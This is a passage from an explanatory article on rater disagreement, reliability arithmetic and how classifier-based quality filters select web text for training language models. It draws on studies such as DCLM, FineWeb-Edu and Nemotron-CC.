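Another way to separate mistakes from real differences is to show raters their earlier answers and ask whether they still accept them. *VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a dataset built this way for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs and explained each label. Two months later, the same four judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. A label that its own annotator rejects is probably a mistake. In this dataset, such mistakes were often mixed in with legitimate differences in interpretation.

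Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) analysed these data in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. Labels on ambiguous sentence pairs had nine times the odds of differing from the consensus, but annotators were less likely than usual to reject their own labels on those pairs (odds ratio 0.68). They evidently stood by their readings of these pairs. The factor of nine is partly circular, because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous pairs from the annotations themselves.

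They conclude that the data fit a separate truth for each annotator better than a single shared one. Their figures only partly support this. When they modelled who accepted whose labels, annotators' strictness as judges accounted for the most variance (1.16), followed by differences between sentence pairs (0.94). The tendency of particular annotators to accept each other's labels accounted for much less (0.23). Strictness is a form of severity and does not show that people read the sentences differently. Four annotators are also very few for estimating how much people vary.

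Rater background can also help show whether disagreement is random error. If disagreement follows expertise or training, it is not random, though one side may still be wrong. Chew and colleagues point out that specialists might form one group and novices another, in which case the disagreement reflects knowledge and averaging would dilute the better judgements. They also note that two raters may agree consistently because they use the same faulty shortcut.

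### Splits that remain with fifty raters

More raters can reveal whether people cluster around one answer or several. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) asked 50 people about each of 500 sentence pairs. Each person moved a slider to show how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. The researchers rescaled each person's scores to remove differences in how harshly people rated and how widely they spread their scores. They also dropped unreliable raters and unusable answers, which left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

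The researchers reasoned that if disagreement were only error around a true answer, the ratings of each pair would form a single bell curve. For each pair, they fitted one curve and a mixture of as many curves as the data supported, then checked which fit better predicted ten ratings they had held back. Most pairs needed only one curve. But in 20% of pairs, a second curve carried more than a fifth of the weight, and where the mixture used extra curves, it usually predicted the held-back ratings better. Raters split, for example, over whether "swatting" something has to be forceful. More raters would make the two peaks in such a case clearer, and the average would settle between them, possibly at a value that few people chose.

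Giving raters more context did not reduce their disagreement, although missing context is a plausible cause of such splits. In a follow-up, the variance of ratings rose from 0.34 when people saw single words to 0.41 with sentences and 0.56 with paragraphs. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski acknowledge that longer texts are more tiring to judge. But tiredness should spread ratings more widely around a single peak, and the advantage of fitting several peaks instead of one also grew between words and sentences.

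Because each person rated a pair only once, the test cannot distinguish whether two peaks come from two groups that consistently disagree or from people who might read the pair either way on a given day. A single broad peak also does not prove that the spread is error, since tastes can vary gradually from person to person. Resolving either question would require the same people to rate the same pairs repeatedly.

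### How reliability grows with more raters

If raters' departures from the common view are independent and equally variable, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of $n$ raters from the reliability of one:

$$\rho_n = \frac{n\rho_1}{1 + (n-1)\rho_1}$$

This is the formula for $\text{ICC}_n$ from the first section in another form. Starting from 0.34, the average that Bornmann and colleagues found for journal reviewers,

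$$\rho_3 = \frac{3 \times 0.34}{1 + 2 \times 0.34} = 0.61 \qquad\qquad \rho_{10} = \frac{10 \times 0.34}{1 + 9 \times 0.34} = 0.84$$

The gain in reliability from each added rater shrinks quickly. The third rater adds 0.10 and the tenth adds about 0.015, and it takes 18 raters to reach a reliability of 0.9. The assumption that raters judge independently can also fail, as it may have at NeurIPS in 2014, where reviewers on the same committee discussed the papers.

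### Selecting with noisy scores

A curator usually cares more about having a good collection than about scoring each item accurately, so noise matters mainly through how much it lowers the average quality of the items kept. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the curator keeps the top 10%. With perfect scores, the cut-off is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. The kept items average 0.1755/0.10 = 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, which is the height of the normal curve at the cut-off divided by the share kept.

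With noisy scores, the expected quality of an item is its standardised score multiplied by $r$, the correlation between score and quality. The gain from selection is therefore $1.755r$. If raters share no bias, $r$ is the square root of the reliability:

| Ratings averaged per item | Reliability | Correlation with quality | Average quality of kept items | Kept items truly in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
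| 1 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 1.02 | 38% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 1.37 | 54% |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1.61 | 71% |
| Perfect score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.755 | 100% |

A single rater this unreliable still delivers 58% of the possible gain. Of the items kept, 62% don't belong in the top tenth, and about one in nine is below average. But most of the wrongly kept items are fairly good, and the collection as a whole is far better than a random sample. Individual errors matter much more to the author of a rejected paper than to someone assembling a billion web pages.

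The same arithmetic applies to a fixed budget. Suppose a curator can pay for 10,000 ratings and needs 1,000 items. Rating 10,000 candidates once and keeping the top 10% gives an average quality of 1.02. Rating 5,000 candidates twice and keeping the top 20% gives 1.00, and rating 3,333 three times and keeping the top 30% gives 0.90. When candidates are plentiful, the money is better spent on rating new candidates than on rating the same ones again. This would not hold for an exam or a test set, where each label has to be right.

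These figures depend on the normal distribution and on a reliability taken from journal manuscripts, which vary less in quality than web pages do.

### What a high reliability can hide

The Spearman–Brown formula treats stable differences in taste as error. In the study by Leder and colleagues, two women's ratings of the paintings correlated at about 0.2, yet the average over roughly 47 women had a reliability of 0.92. That average reliably measures how much a painting is liked overall, but it predicts one woman's preferences poorly. Based on the variances in the table above, even a perfect average would correlate at only 0.50 with a woman's own stable preferences for paintings, compared with 0.80 for faces. Whether this is a loss depends on who the ratings are meant to serve, a group or a person. A later section compares training methods that keep these individual differences.

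Shared bias is a more serious problem because it raises reliability. Suppose half of the reviewers' 0.34 agreement comes from quality and the other half from an unrelated shared liking for a certain style. Adding raters still moves the reliability of the average towards 1, but the average's correlation with quality can never exceed 0.71. Ten raters would yield a gain of 1.14 instead of 1.61, even though their agreement would be the same in both cases. A strict cut-off makes such a bias more damaging, for reasons given in the section on which writing the filters favour.

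Panels of language models also have this problem, and its size can be measured. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the panel is equivalent to $n/(1 + (n-1)\bar\rho)$ independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten models on 1,133 pairs of answers and found a correlation of 0.206, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise this above $1/0.206$, or about 4.9. Using different model families or prompts did not remove the shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39, which makes its nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, but if their errors had been independent, this would be expected on less than one item in the whole test. The answer key may be wrong on some of those items, but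 about half of the confusions came from seeing contradictions that were not there, which looks like a shared bias.

*Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) shows what averaging does when a bias of this kind dominates. Hardy and Kim had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons, then compared the ratings with those of trained observers and with estimates of how much each teacher's pupils learned. The models agreed with each other more than with the observers. Combining their ratings, either by giving more weight to models that did best on teaching benchmarks or by counting only unanimous verdicts, often made the ratings match pupils' learning less well. Combining models removes the errors peculiar to each and keeps what they have in common, and on several aspects of teaching, what they had in common was negatively correlated with learning. The observers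 watched videos while the models saw only text, and estimates of a teacher's effect on learning are noisy. But that noise would pull the correlations towards zero, and does not explain why unanimous verdicts matched learning less well than single models' ratings did.

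## How a quality filter turns a few examples into a score

When several raters score a page, a developer can see when they disagree. A quality filter gives each page one score from one classifier, which hides any such disagreement.

### From reference set to cutoff

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, set out the usual procedure and then test what it selects. The steps are:

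1. Choose a reference set, such as Wikipedia articles or answers to questions. It is usually far too small to train a language model on.
2. Sample ordinary web pages as a contrast.
3. Turn every document into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Some filters count words and short phrases. Others use a small neural network that gives similar vectors to texts with similar content.
4. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart, with reference documents labelled 1 and web pages labelled 0. A common choice is logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and converts it to a probability.
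5. Run the classifier on the whole crawl. Each page's score is the estimated probability that it came from the reference set.
6. Keep the top fraction, for instance the 10% of pages with the highest scores.

Building a quality filter hides disagreement at three steps. First, developers who choose Wikipedia as the reference set don't record whether other people would have chosen it, or whether its editors disagreed about the articles. Second, they label every reference text as equally good, including the weak ones, and every sampled web page as equally bad, including the excellent ones. Third, they apply a cutoff to the continuous score, so a page just above it is treated like the best page in the crawl and a page just below it is removed.

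The classifier's only information about quality is where each example came from. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) describes a rebuilt version of the filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The rebuilt filter used 240 million words of reference text and as many of ordinary web text, and its accuracy on new documents was 91.7%. It could usually tell which of the two collections a document came from, but the figure doesn't measure how often it was right about quality.

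### What an ideal classifier ranks by

Suppose the classifier were ideal and always gave the true probability that a document came from the reference set. Write $p_{ref}(x)$ for the probability of drawing document $x$ from the reference set and $p_{web}(x)$ for the probability of drawing it from the web sample. If the training examples contain equal numbers of each, Bayes' rule gives the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{ref}(x)}{p_{ref}(x) + p_{web}(x)} = \frac{r(x)}{1 + r(x)} \qquad\text{where}\qquad r(x) = \frac{p_{ref}(x)}{p_{web}(x)}$$

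The score rises with $r$, so ranking pages by score gives the same order as ranking them by this ratio. Unequal numbers of examples would change the scores but not the order.

A high score therefore doesn't mean a page is typical of the reference set. Suppose tutorials make up 10% of the reference set and 5% of the web sample, while worked exam answers make up 1% and 0.05%. The ratio is 2 for tutorials and 20 for exam answers, which gives scores of 0.67 and 0.95. The filter ranks exam answers first, although tutorials are ten times as common in the reference set. A cutoff of 0.9 would drop every tutorial. A cutoff of 0.6 would keep both kinds in the web's proportions, with 100 tutorials for every exam answer instead of the 10 in the reference set.

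Features that are equally common in both collections don't affect a page's score. If the reference set contains as many factual errors as the web does, errors alone won't lower the score. Any feature that differs between the collections can affect it, whether or not that feature has anything to do with quality. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) ran into this in *DataComp-LM*, usually called DCLM, when they used Wikipedia as a reference set. At least one of the headings "See Also" and "References" appears in 90% of Wikipedia articles. A classifier could have recognised Wikipedia by these headings, so the team deleted them before training.

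The score also depends on which pages the classifier learns to distinguish from the reference set. Li and colleagues drew their web sample from text that simple rules had already cleaned, so their classifier had to separate the reference set from fairly ordinary pages rather than spam. Contrasting the same reference set with a raw crawl would produce a different ranking.

Labelling good web pages as 0 lowers the maximum score, but an ideal classifier would still put the pages in the same order. For example, if 10% of the web sample is indistinguishable from the reference set, the ratio can't exceed 10 and the score can't exceed 0.91. Real classifiers only approximate the ratio because their input is a document's vector rather than the document itself.

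### Filters with a chosen reference set

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes the filter for GPT-3, which used Wikipedia, a collection of books and a dataset called WebText as the reference set, and unfiltered Common Crawl as the contrast. Filtering cut the crawl from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes WebText as pages outside Wikipedia that were linked in posts on the forum Reddit with at least 3 karma, meaning votes for a post minus votes against it. People voted on the post and may not have been judging the linked page. A score of 3 could also come from three people who agreed or from a much larger group that split almost evenly.

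The GPT-3 filter had no fixed cutoff. It kept a page whenever a random number, drawn from a Pareto distribution with parameter 9, exceeded one minus the page's score. With the software function that Brown and colleagues used, the chance of keeping a page with score $s$ is

$$P(\text{keep}) = (2 - s)^{-9}$$

The filter always keeps a page that scores 1. It keeps 42% of pages that score 0.9, 2.6% of those that score 0.5, and about one in 500 of those that score 0. Brown and colleagues wanted mostly high-scoring pages but also some that were unlike the reference set. This random selection reduces any bias the reference set introduces, because it doesn't completely exclude any type of page.

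Later developers varied the strictness, often for practical reasons. *The Pile* (2021), an open dataset, used the same lottery with a parameter of 3, which kept 23.9% of pages. Its makers chose 3 because it yielded the amount of text they needed; a parameter of 9 would have kept only 6.0%. According to *AboutMe* (2024), Meta replaced the lottery with a yes-or-no decision for the original LLaMA model. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) tested the effect of strictness by training models of 1.3 billion parameters on equal amounts of text from filters of six different strengths. According to the summary in *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), aggressive filtering could lower performance on a wide range of tasks because resemblance to the reference set was a poor stand-in for usefulness.

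Li and colleagues tested which reference set works best. For each set, they trained a classifier on 200,000 reference documents and 200,000 web pages, then used it to select the top-scoring 10% of the same crawl. They trained a model with about 7 billion parameters on each selection. Only the reference set differed between runs. Their core score averages 22 tasks, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, is shown as plain accuracy, for which guessing gives 25%.

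| Reference set | Core score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction data and Reddit explanations | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| GPT-3-like mix of Wikipedia, books and linked pages | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| No classifier | 38.3 | 25.4 |

The last row comes from a separate comparison in the same paper, with the same model size and training settings. If it is comparable to the other rows, all three conventional reference sets did worse on the core score than using no classifier. That would be evidence against the common view that high-quality text is edited text. The best reference set was half OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of largely machine-written instructions and answers, and half posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

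Li and colleagues say they could not explore how much results vary between training runs, so the one-point gap between Wikipedia and linked pages may be noise. A gap of 3.5 points or more is less likely to be. Many of the core tasks consist of questions with short answers, which may favour a reference set made of questions and answers. The comparison shows which reference set worked best for these tasks at this model size, but it doesn't show that forum explanations are better written than encyclopaedia articles.

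The Reddit half of the reference set also shows how votes become labels. For each question, Li and colleagues kept only the answer with the highest karma, if it scored at least 5 and the post had at least three comments. They broke ties by choosing the longer answer. In the classifier's training data, each winning answer had the label 1, whether it had won by one vote or a thousand, and the label didn't record that some voters had preferred another answer.

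### Filters that copy a language model's scores

The other main design replaces the reference set with a written definition of quality. To build FineWeb-Edu, a widely used open dataset, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 70B score 460,000 random web pages for educational value. The prompt is additive, and each point has its own condition:

- one point for some basic information relevant to education, even among advertisements;
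- a second if the page addresses educational matters, though perhaps superficially or in a disorganised way;
- a third if it is coherent, suits educational use and introduces concepts from school curricula;
- a fourth if it resembles a textbook chapter or tutorial, with clear writing and little irrelevant material;
- a fifth if it is outstanding and perfectly suited to teaching at primary or grade school.

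Llama had to write a justification of up to 100 words before giving its total. Penedo and colleagues aimed the prompt at school-level knowledge so that the model would not favour highly technical pages, such as abstracts of research papers. That is sensible for some purposes, but someone building a model for scientists would probably have written a different prompt.

Running a 70-billion-parameter model on the entire crawl would cost too much, so Penedo and colleagues trained a small regression model to predict Llama's score from a page's vector. They trained it on 410,000 of the scored pages and kept 50,000 to check it. They then used the small model to score all of FineWeb, rounded each score to a whole number, and put pages with a 3 or higher into FineWeb-Edu. This reduced the dataset from 15 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) to 1.3 trillion.

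The ratio in the previous formula does not apply here because there is no contrast sample. An ideal regression predicts the average score that Llama would give to pages with the same vector. If two equally common sorts of page have the same vector, and Llama gives one sort a 1 and the other a 5, all of them get a 3 and pass.

Penedo and colleagues report an F1 score of 82% at the cutoff of 3. F1 combines the share of pages kept by the filter that Llama had rated 3 or higher with the share of all pages Llama rated 3 or higher that the filter kept. The score therefore measures how closely a small model's ratings agree with a large model's, not whether either model's ratings are valid.

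In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had three master's students apply the same prompt to each of 100 pages. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers chose pages whose classifier scores had changed most when a language model reworded them in the style of Wikipedia, so the sample was not random. A later section discusses this style bias. Still, when the cutoff is a whole number, a gap of this size could determine whether many pages near the cutoff are kept.

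Penedo and colleagues chose the cutoff by training models on data filtered at different thresholds and comparing their benchmark scores. A threshold of 3 gave the best balance between tests of knowledge and reasoning and other tests such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. At that setting, a model trained on 350 billion tokens scored 37% on MMLU, up from 33% without the educational filter, and 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, up from 46%. These large gains explain why other developers adopted the design. Because benchmarks determined the cutoff, the line between "educational" and "not educational" reflects the mix of tests as much as the wording of the prompt.

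Later filters vary the labels. In *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of English and French models, a language model sorts pages into low, medium and high quality, and a smaller classifier reproduces those labels with an F1 of about 75%. Of 2,493 pages the language model had labeled high, the classifier labeled 1,930 high, 531 medium and 32 low. Most of these errors were off by one level, but a filter that keeps only "high" pages would lose more than a fifth of the 2,493.

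*Edu-QuRating* (2026) splits quality into separate scores, learned from a language model's comparisons of pairs of pages. It keeps pages that are above the median on all three of factual accuracy, lesson engagement and pedagogical structure, or 16.12% of 322 million rows. If the three scores were unrelated, 12.5% would pass, and if they always ranked pages identically, 50% would. So the scores are only loosely related, at least among these pages, which had already passed the FineWeb-Edu filter and may vary less in quality than the web at large. A single quality score would not show how often a page scores high on one measure and low on another.

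### How far two filters agree

Two filters can disagree, just as two reviewers can. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), which describes an Nvidia dataset, compares the pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier and a DCLM-based classifier select from one snapshot of Common Crawl. Only 368 web domains appear in the top 1,000 for both classifiers. Nvidia therefore combined several classifiers to catch good pages that any one of them would miss, though this also lets in more of each classifier's mistakes. *Edu-QuRating* instead requires a page to pass on every criterion, which discards any page on which the scores conflict.

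The selections lead to models with different strengths. *SmolLM2* (2025) compares models trained on 350 billion tokens of each dataset. FineWeb-Edu did better on MMLU, ARC and another set of science questions, while DCLM did better on HellaSwag and a test of common sense. A mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM came close to the better dataset on most tests. The gap also varied with language in *CCI3.0-HQ* (2024), a study of Chinese web text. The FineWeb-Edu design scored 0.329 on Chinese benchmarks against 0.305 for the DCLM design, but their overall averages were nearly equal, at 0.350 and 0.348.

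Li and colleagues got a different result on MMLU. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on about 280 billion tokens, and the model trained on DCLM scored 50.8% while the one trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3%. Model size may explain part of the conflict, and so may the scoring method. Li and colleagues scored each model by the probability it gave to the letter of the right answer. When they used the probability of the whole answer text instead, the two models performed about equally well, so which filter looks better on a benchmark can depend on how the benchmark is scored.

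Newer filters often combine the two designs. The reference set for *MiniCPM4* (2025), a family of small models, includes pages that a language model scored above 4, instruction data, Reddit explanations and machine-written textbook material. Its developers reason that training examples that improve a language model should also be good examples for a classifier. They therefore judge text by how much it helps a model, which can at least be measured, instead of by how good the writing is.

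### Why the filtered data do not resemble the reference set

Many developers assume a filter works by finding more text like the reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this by filtering the same crawl with five reference sets at many levels of strictness and training a 350-million-parameter model on each selection. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier half of the school science questions. The exception was a reference set of mathematical web pages, where the strictest setting lowered accuracy, probably because the selection had become too specialised.

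They also measured how well each model predicted the text of its own reference set. If filtering brought the data closer to the reference set, the predictions should have kept improving as the filter got stricter. For every set except ARC-Easy, the predictions improved at first and then got worse. For two of the sets, OpenOrca (instructions and answers) and KnowledgePile (web pages chosen for their knowledge content), models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

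The ratio explains the pattern because a strict cutoff excludes pages that resemble the more ordinary parts of the reference set, like the tutorials in the example above. The procedure in effect filters the reference set as well as the crawl. When Nait Saada and colleagues divided KnowledgePile into tenths by score, stricter filtering steadily improved predictions of the top tenth and made predictions of the bottom tenth much worse.

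This hidden filtering helps. Further training on the top tenth of KnowledgePile raised a model's ARC-Easy accuracy, while the same amount of training on all of KnowledgePile did not. Nait Saada and colleagues also tried importance sampling, which picks web pages so that the selection matches the reference set as closely as possible. With OpenOrca as the reference set, the resulting model predicted OpenOrca better than one trained on ordinarily filtered data, but its benchmark accuracy was lower. Importance sampling beat ordinary filtering on the benchmark only when the benchmark itself was the reference set.

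Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether developers with a large enough reference set would do better to train on it directly. OpenOrca is too small for that, so they used it to select the top 20% of the crawl and treated the result as a large reference set. They then filtered the crawl again, using this set as the examples, and kept the top 1%. A model trained on that 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, against 50.1% for a model trained on the large reference set.

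They take this as evidence that filtering can beat training on high-quality data even when such data are plentiful. The experiment tests a narrower claim, because the large set was itself filtered web text and not OpenOrca. It compares a very strict selection with a much looser one from a related filter. The further training on KnowledgePile is better evidence for the general point, because it used the reference texts themselves.

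### Testing the score as a measure of quality

Nait Saada and colleagues then asked whether the score behaves like a measure of quality at all. They propose a test that they call data-conditioning. Let $\mathcal{L}(A, B)$ be the prediction error on text $B$ of a model trained on text $A$. A clean dataset is better conditioned than a dirty one if

$$\mathcal{L}(\text{clean}, \text{dirty}) \le \mathcal{L}(\text{dirty}, \text{dirty})$$

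In words, the model trained on clean text predicts the dirty text at least as well as a model trained on the dirty text. With unlimited data and perfect training, the clean-text model could at best tie, because no other text prepares a model to predict dirty text better than dirty text does. In practice, clean text can be easier to learn from.

The test mostly worked on artificial data. Nait Saada and colleagues made documents worse by shuffling their words, and models trained on less shuffled collections usually did better on the more heavily shuffled ones too. Filter scores based on OpenOrca did not produce the same kind of order. When the researchers divided the crawl into slices by score, models trained on middle-scoring slices predicted both the bottom 30% and the top 5% better than models trained on those two slices did. The researchers suggest that the middle slices may be more diverse.

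A filter can fail this test and still be useful, since people don't filter a crawl to improve predictions of the discarded pages. But the failure is evidence against treating every increase in score as an improvement in the text.

One of their filters also favored shorter pages, a preference unrelated to quality. It had learned this from its OpenOrca training examples, which are shorter than typical web documents. Their first attempt to correct the bias by controlling the length of the training examples failed, but their second worked. The filter based on KnowledgePile did not have this bias. A bias like this is shared across all the scores because one classifier rates every page in the crawl, and running it again would reproduce the bias exactly.

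No reference set was best on every task, and Nait Saada and colleagues found no clear rule for how strict the cutoff should be. They conclude that filters are valuable mainly for removing bad pages, not for finding a small golden subset. Reviewers, too, separate poor work from good more easily than they rank good work. But the conclusion fits poorly with their own results, in which accuracy usually kept rising as the selection shrank. It also fits poorly with those of Li and colleagues, whose core score fell from 41.0 when they kept 10% of pages to 39.8 at 15% and 38.7 at 20%. Repeating the top 5% of pages seven times, as described earlier for Olmo 3, relies on the score to separate excellent pages from merely good ones, which is the use with the weakest evidence.

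## Whether judgements of a web page predict its value for training

The most reliable way to compare two quality filters is to train a model on each filter's selection and test both models, but this is slow and takes a lot of computing. Checking the filters against people's opinions of a few hundred pages takes much less time and computing, but it can replace training only if the pages people approve of are also the pages that help a model. Li and colleagues tested this for DCLM and found little sign that it was true.

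### What the DCLM volunteers judged

Li and colleagues drew 499 random pages from a crawl that had been deduplicated and filtered with simple rules, but not with a quality classifier. Sixteen unpaid AI graduate students and professors marked the pages as good or bad for training a language model, and three people judged each page. The written instructions asked them to consider the benchmark tasks the model would face and everyday requests such as writing a letter or cooking a dish, and to look out for harmful content, including vulgar language and personal information. In the examples they received, a recipe for five-spice noodles was good, while a prayer group's dial-in schedule and a sales page for a 1980s rock radio show were bad.

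Raw agreement was 71%. All three people agreed on 281 pages, and the 71% follows from that count. Three labels form three pairs. On a unanimous page all three pairs agree, and on a page that splits two to one, only one pair does. The other 218 pages therefore contribute a third each:

$$p_o = \frac{281 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 218}{499} = 0.709$$

Kappa also depends on the share of labels that were "good". If the labels were evenly split, $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is $(0.709 - 0.5)/0.5$, or about 0.42. If 70% of them were "bad", $p_e$ is 0.58 and kappa is about 0.31. Both figures are above the average of 0.17 for journal reviewers, but web pages, such as a recipe and a phone schedule, differ from each other far more than manuscripts do.

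Li and colleagues treated the majority label as correct, although one of the three judges disagreed with it on 44% of the pages. If kappa is 0.42, the average of three labels has a reliability of about 0.68 by the Spearman–Brown formula, so three other judges would have reversed a fair number of the majority labels.

### Matching people and training good models

Li and colleagues measured how well each filter agreed with the volunteers using ROC-AUC, the probability that the filter scores a random page the volunteers called good above a random page they called bad. Guessing yields 50% and perfect agreement yields 100%. For each filter, they then trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on roughly the top 15% of pages and measured its core score, the average over 22 tasks described in the previous section.

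AskLLM, a filter that prompts a language model to say whether a page would be helpful, agreed most closely with the volunteers. Its ROC-AUC was about 82%, but the model trained on the pages it selected had a core score of only about 28.5. Several filters built with fastText, a fast classifier that works from words and short phrases, led to scores above 31. The best and worst fastText filters both had a ROC-AUC of about 73%, so agreement with the volunteers also did not predict which of those two was better.

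The results were much the same for the 281 unanimous pages. Filters that agreed more with the volunteers led to somewhat better models on StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning, but worse ones on SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension. Both relationships were weak, with an $R^2$ below 0.3, and most other tasks showed no relationship.

Li and colleagues conclude that human intuition may not reliably identify the most useful documents, and they suspect that people's choices would lack diversity. A volunteer judging a recipe page on its own can't know whether the corpus already holds a million similar ones. The value of a page for training depends partly on the other pages in the corpus, so someone who judged every page perfectly on its own could still assemble a poor corpus.

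The small size of the models is probably not a serious problem, because Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between results at 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters across ten ways of curating data. The gap between AskLLM and the better filters, about 2.5 points, is also more than noise. In tests of duplicate removal at the same model size, Li and colleagues treated a one-point difference as ordinary variation.

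A bigger problem with the comparison is that nobody trained a model on pages that people had chosen. The experiment compares filters, and AskLLM differs from a fastText classifier in many ways besides its agreement with the volunteers. AskLLM also improved results somewhat in a separate comparison at the same size, scoring 28.6, against 27.5 with no classifier and 30.2 for the best fastText filter.

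ROC-AUC is also an awkward measure for this purpose because it counts mistakes anywhere in the ranking, while the training data come only from the top. A filter can have a high ROC-AUC because it reliably ranks junk below ordinary pages, and still rank the best pages badly.

The volunteers had to predict which pages would help a model, which people have little practice doing, and also reject harmful pages, even though these may be informative. Good writing could therefore be useful for training even if their predictions were poor. The predictions were also judged only by the core tasks, and a corpus could easily make a model better at writing essays without improving its scores on those tasks.

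Still, other results from Li and colleagues support the same conclusion and involve far more text. They replaced a third of the web text in several corpora with a mix of Wikipedia, books, research papers, code and answers from the Stack Exchange forums, sources that developers generally consider high quality. This raised the core score of three weaker web corpora by 1.4 to 2.2 points, but lowered that of DCLM's own filtered corpus from 31.1 to 29.9. Adding only the highest-scoring documents from Wikipedia, books, research papers or code did not help. Since the length of training was fixed, every encyclopaedia article displaced filtered web text, which was evidently at least as useful for these tasks.

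Links are another kind of human judgement, and filtering by them worked no better. A page has a high PageRank if many well-linked pages link to it. Keeping only the top 20% of pages by PageRank gave a core score of 26.1, worse than using no quality filter.

### What training does for annotators

Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Quality Across Languages*, took more care over their labels. They were building JQL, a filter for 35 European languages, and needed human scores to decide which language models to trust as raters. Their 15 annotators, who had backgrounds in computer science, English, physics and mathematics, scored pages for educational value from 0 to 5, using the FineWeb-Edu prompt as their guide. In a pilot without a training session, some annotators partly misunderstood the task despite having written guidelines. The DCLM volunteers had only written instructions and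 examples, so some of their disagreement may have come from similar misunderstandings.

Three trained annotators scored each of 511 documents. Ali and colleagues call the agreement high because at least two of the three gave the same score on 78.5% of documents, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, and all three scores lay within two points of each other on 86% of documents. Both percentages are far above chance. If annotators picked among the six scores at random, at least two would match on 44% of documents, and all three would fall within two points on 39%.

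JQL's 78.5% is the share of cases in which a majority of annotators agreed, not the raw agreement between pairs of annotators. The DCLM volunteers would have scored 100% on this measure, because three good-or-bad labels always produce a majority. Raw agreement between pairs of JQL annotators could be anywhere from 26%, if every majority was two to one, to 78.5%, if every majority was unanimous.

A two-point gap is also wide for a filter that discards pages scoring below 3. Scores of 2, 3 and 4 count as close agreement, even though one of the three annotators would have discarded the page. The gap was three points or more on 14% of documents. Ali and colleagues inspected the few documents with the widest gaps and judged their educational value to be highly subjective, so more annotator training would probably not have resolved those disagreements.

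The sample also makes the language models look better. It contains 100 documents for each score from 0 to 4 that Llama had assigned, plus the 11 available documents with a 5, so the scores are spread much more evenly than in a crawl. Ali and colleagues chose models by Spearman correlation, which compares the order of two sets of scores and ignores their exact values. Including documents with a wide range of scores raises that correlation for the same reason it raises the intraclass correlation.

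They then trained small classifiers on the chosen models' scores, and this filter produced better training data than the rule-based filter of an existing multilingual dataset. So people's judgements can guide developers to a useful filter. This is consistent with the DCLM result, since AskLLM also beat a corpus filtered only by rules. A comparison with rules can't show whether closer agreement with people makes one classifier better than another.

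### Beam's two kinds of test

The AI company Reflection looked at this more directly when it chose a quality classifier for Beam, a large open-weight model (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). It first tried the classifiers from DCLM and FineWeb-Edu on a small set of hand-picked pages with clear-cut labels, including some meant to mislead a classifier, such as well-written pages on taboo subjects. Both did badly, so Reflection had a strong language model label several hundred thousand pages as "keep" or "drop", then trained a fastText classifier and a proprietary one on those labels. The kappa between the language model's labels and those on the hand-picked pages was 0.82.

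Reflection compared the four classifiers in three ways:

| Test | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu | Reflection's fastText | Reflection's proprietary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the language model's labels on ordinary web pages (ROC-AUC) | 0.595 | 0.664 | 0.850 | 0.949 |
| Separating the hand-picked good and bad pages (ROC-AUC) | 0.648 | 0.517 | 0.746 | 0.913 |
| Matching a language model's ranking of about 100 pages (Spearman) | 0.017 | 0.371 | 0.687 | 0.878 |

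Reflection then tested the classifiers by training models. It used each classifier to sort the same English web text into quality tiers, repeated the higher tiers more often on a common schedule, and trained a series of increasingly large models on the result. The measure was compute efficiency:

$$\text{compute efficiency} = \frac{\text{computing the baseline would need to reach the same error}}{\text{computing actually used}}$$

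The error measures how badly a model predicts new web text. To estimate how much computing the baseline would need to match another model's error, Reflection fitted a curve of the form $L = aC^b + c$ to the baseline's error $L$ at several amounts of computing $C$. The proprietary classifier scored 1.35 against the DCLM classifier, which means that a developer who ranked pages with the DCLM classifier would need 35% more computing to get an equally good model. Reflection treats differences below 5% as noise.

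According to the report, the classifiers came out in the same order as in the tests that need fewer resources, which Reflection takes as a reason to rely on those tests. That can't be quite right for all four classifiers, because FineWeb-Edu beats DCLM on two of those tests and loses on the third. The only consistent results are that Reflection's two classifiers beat the two public ones and that the proprietary one came first.

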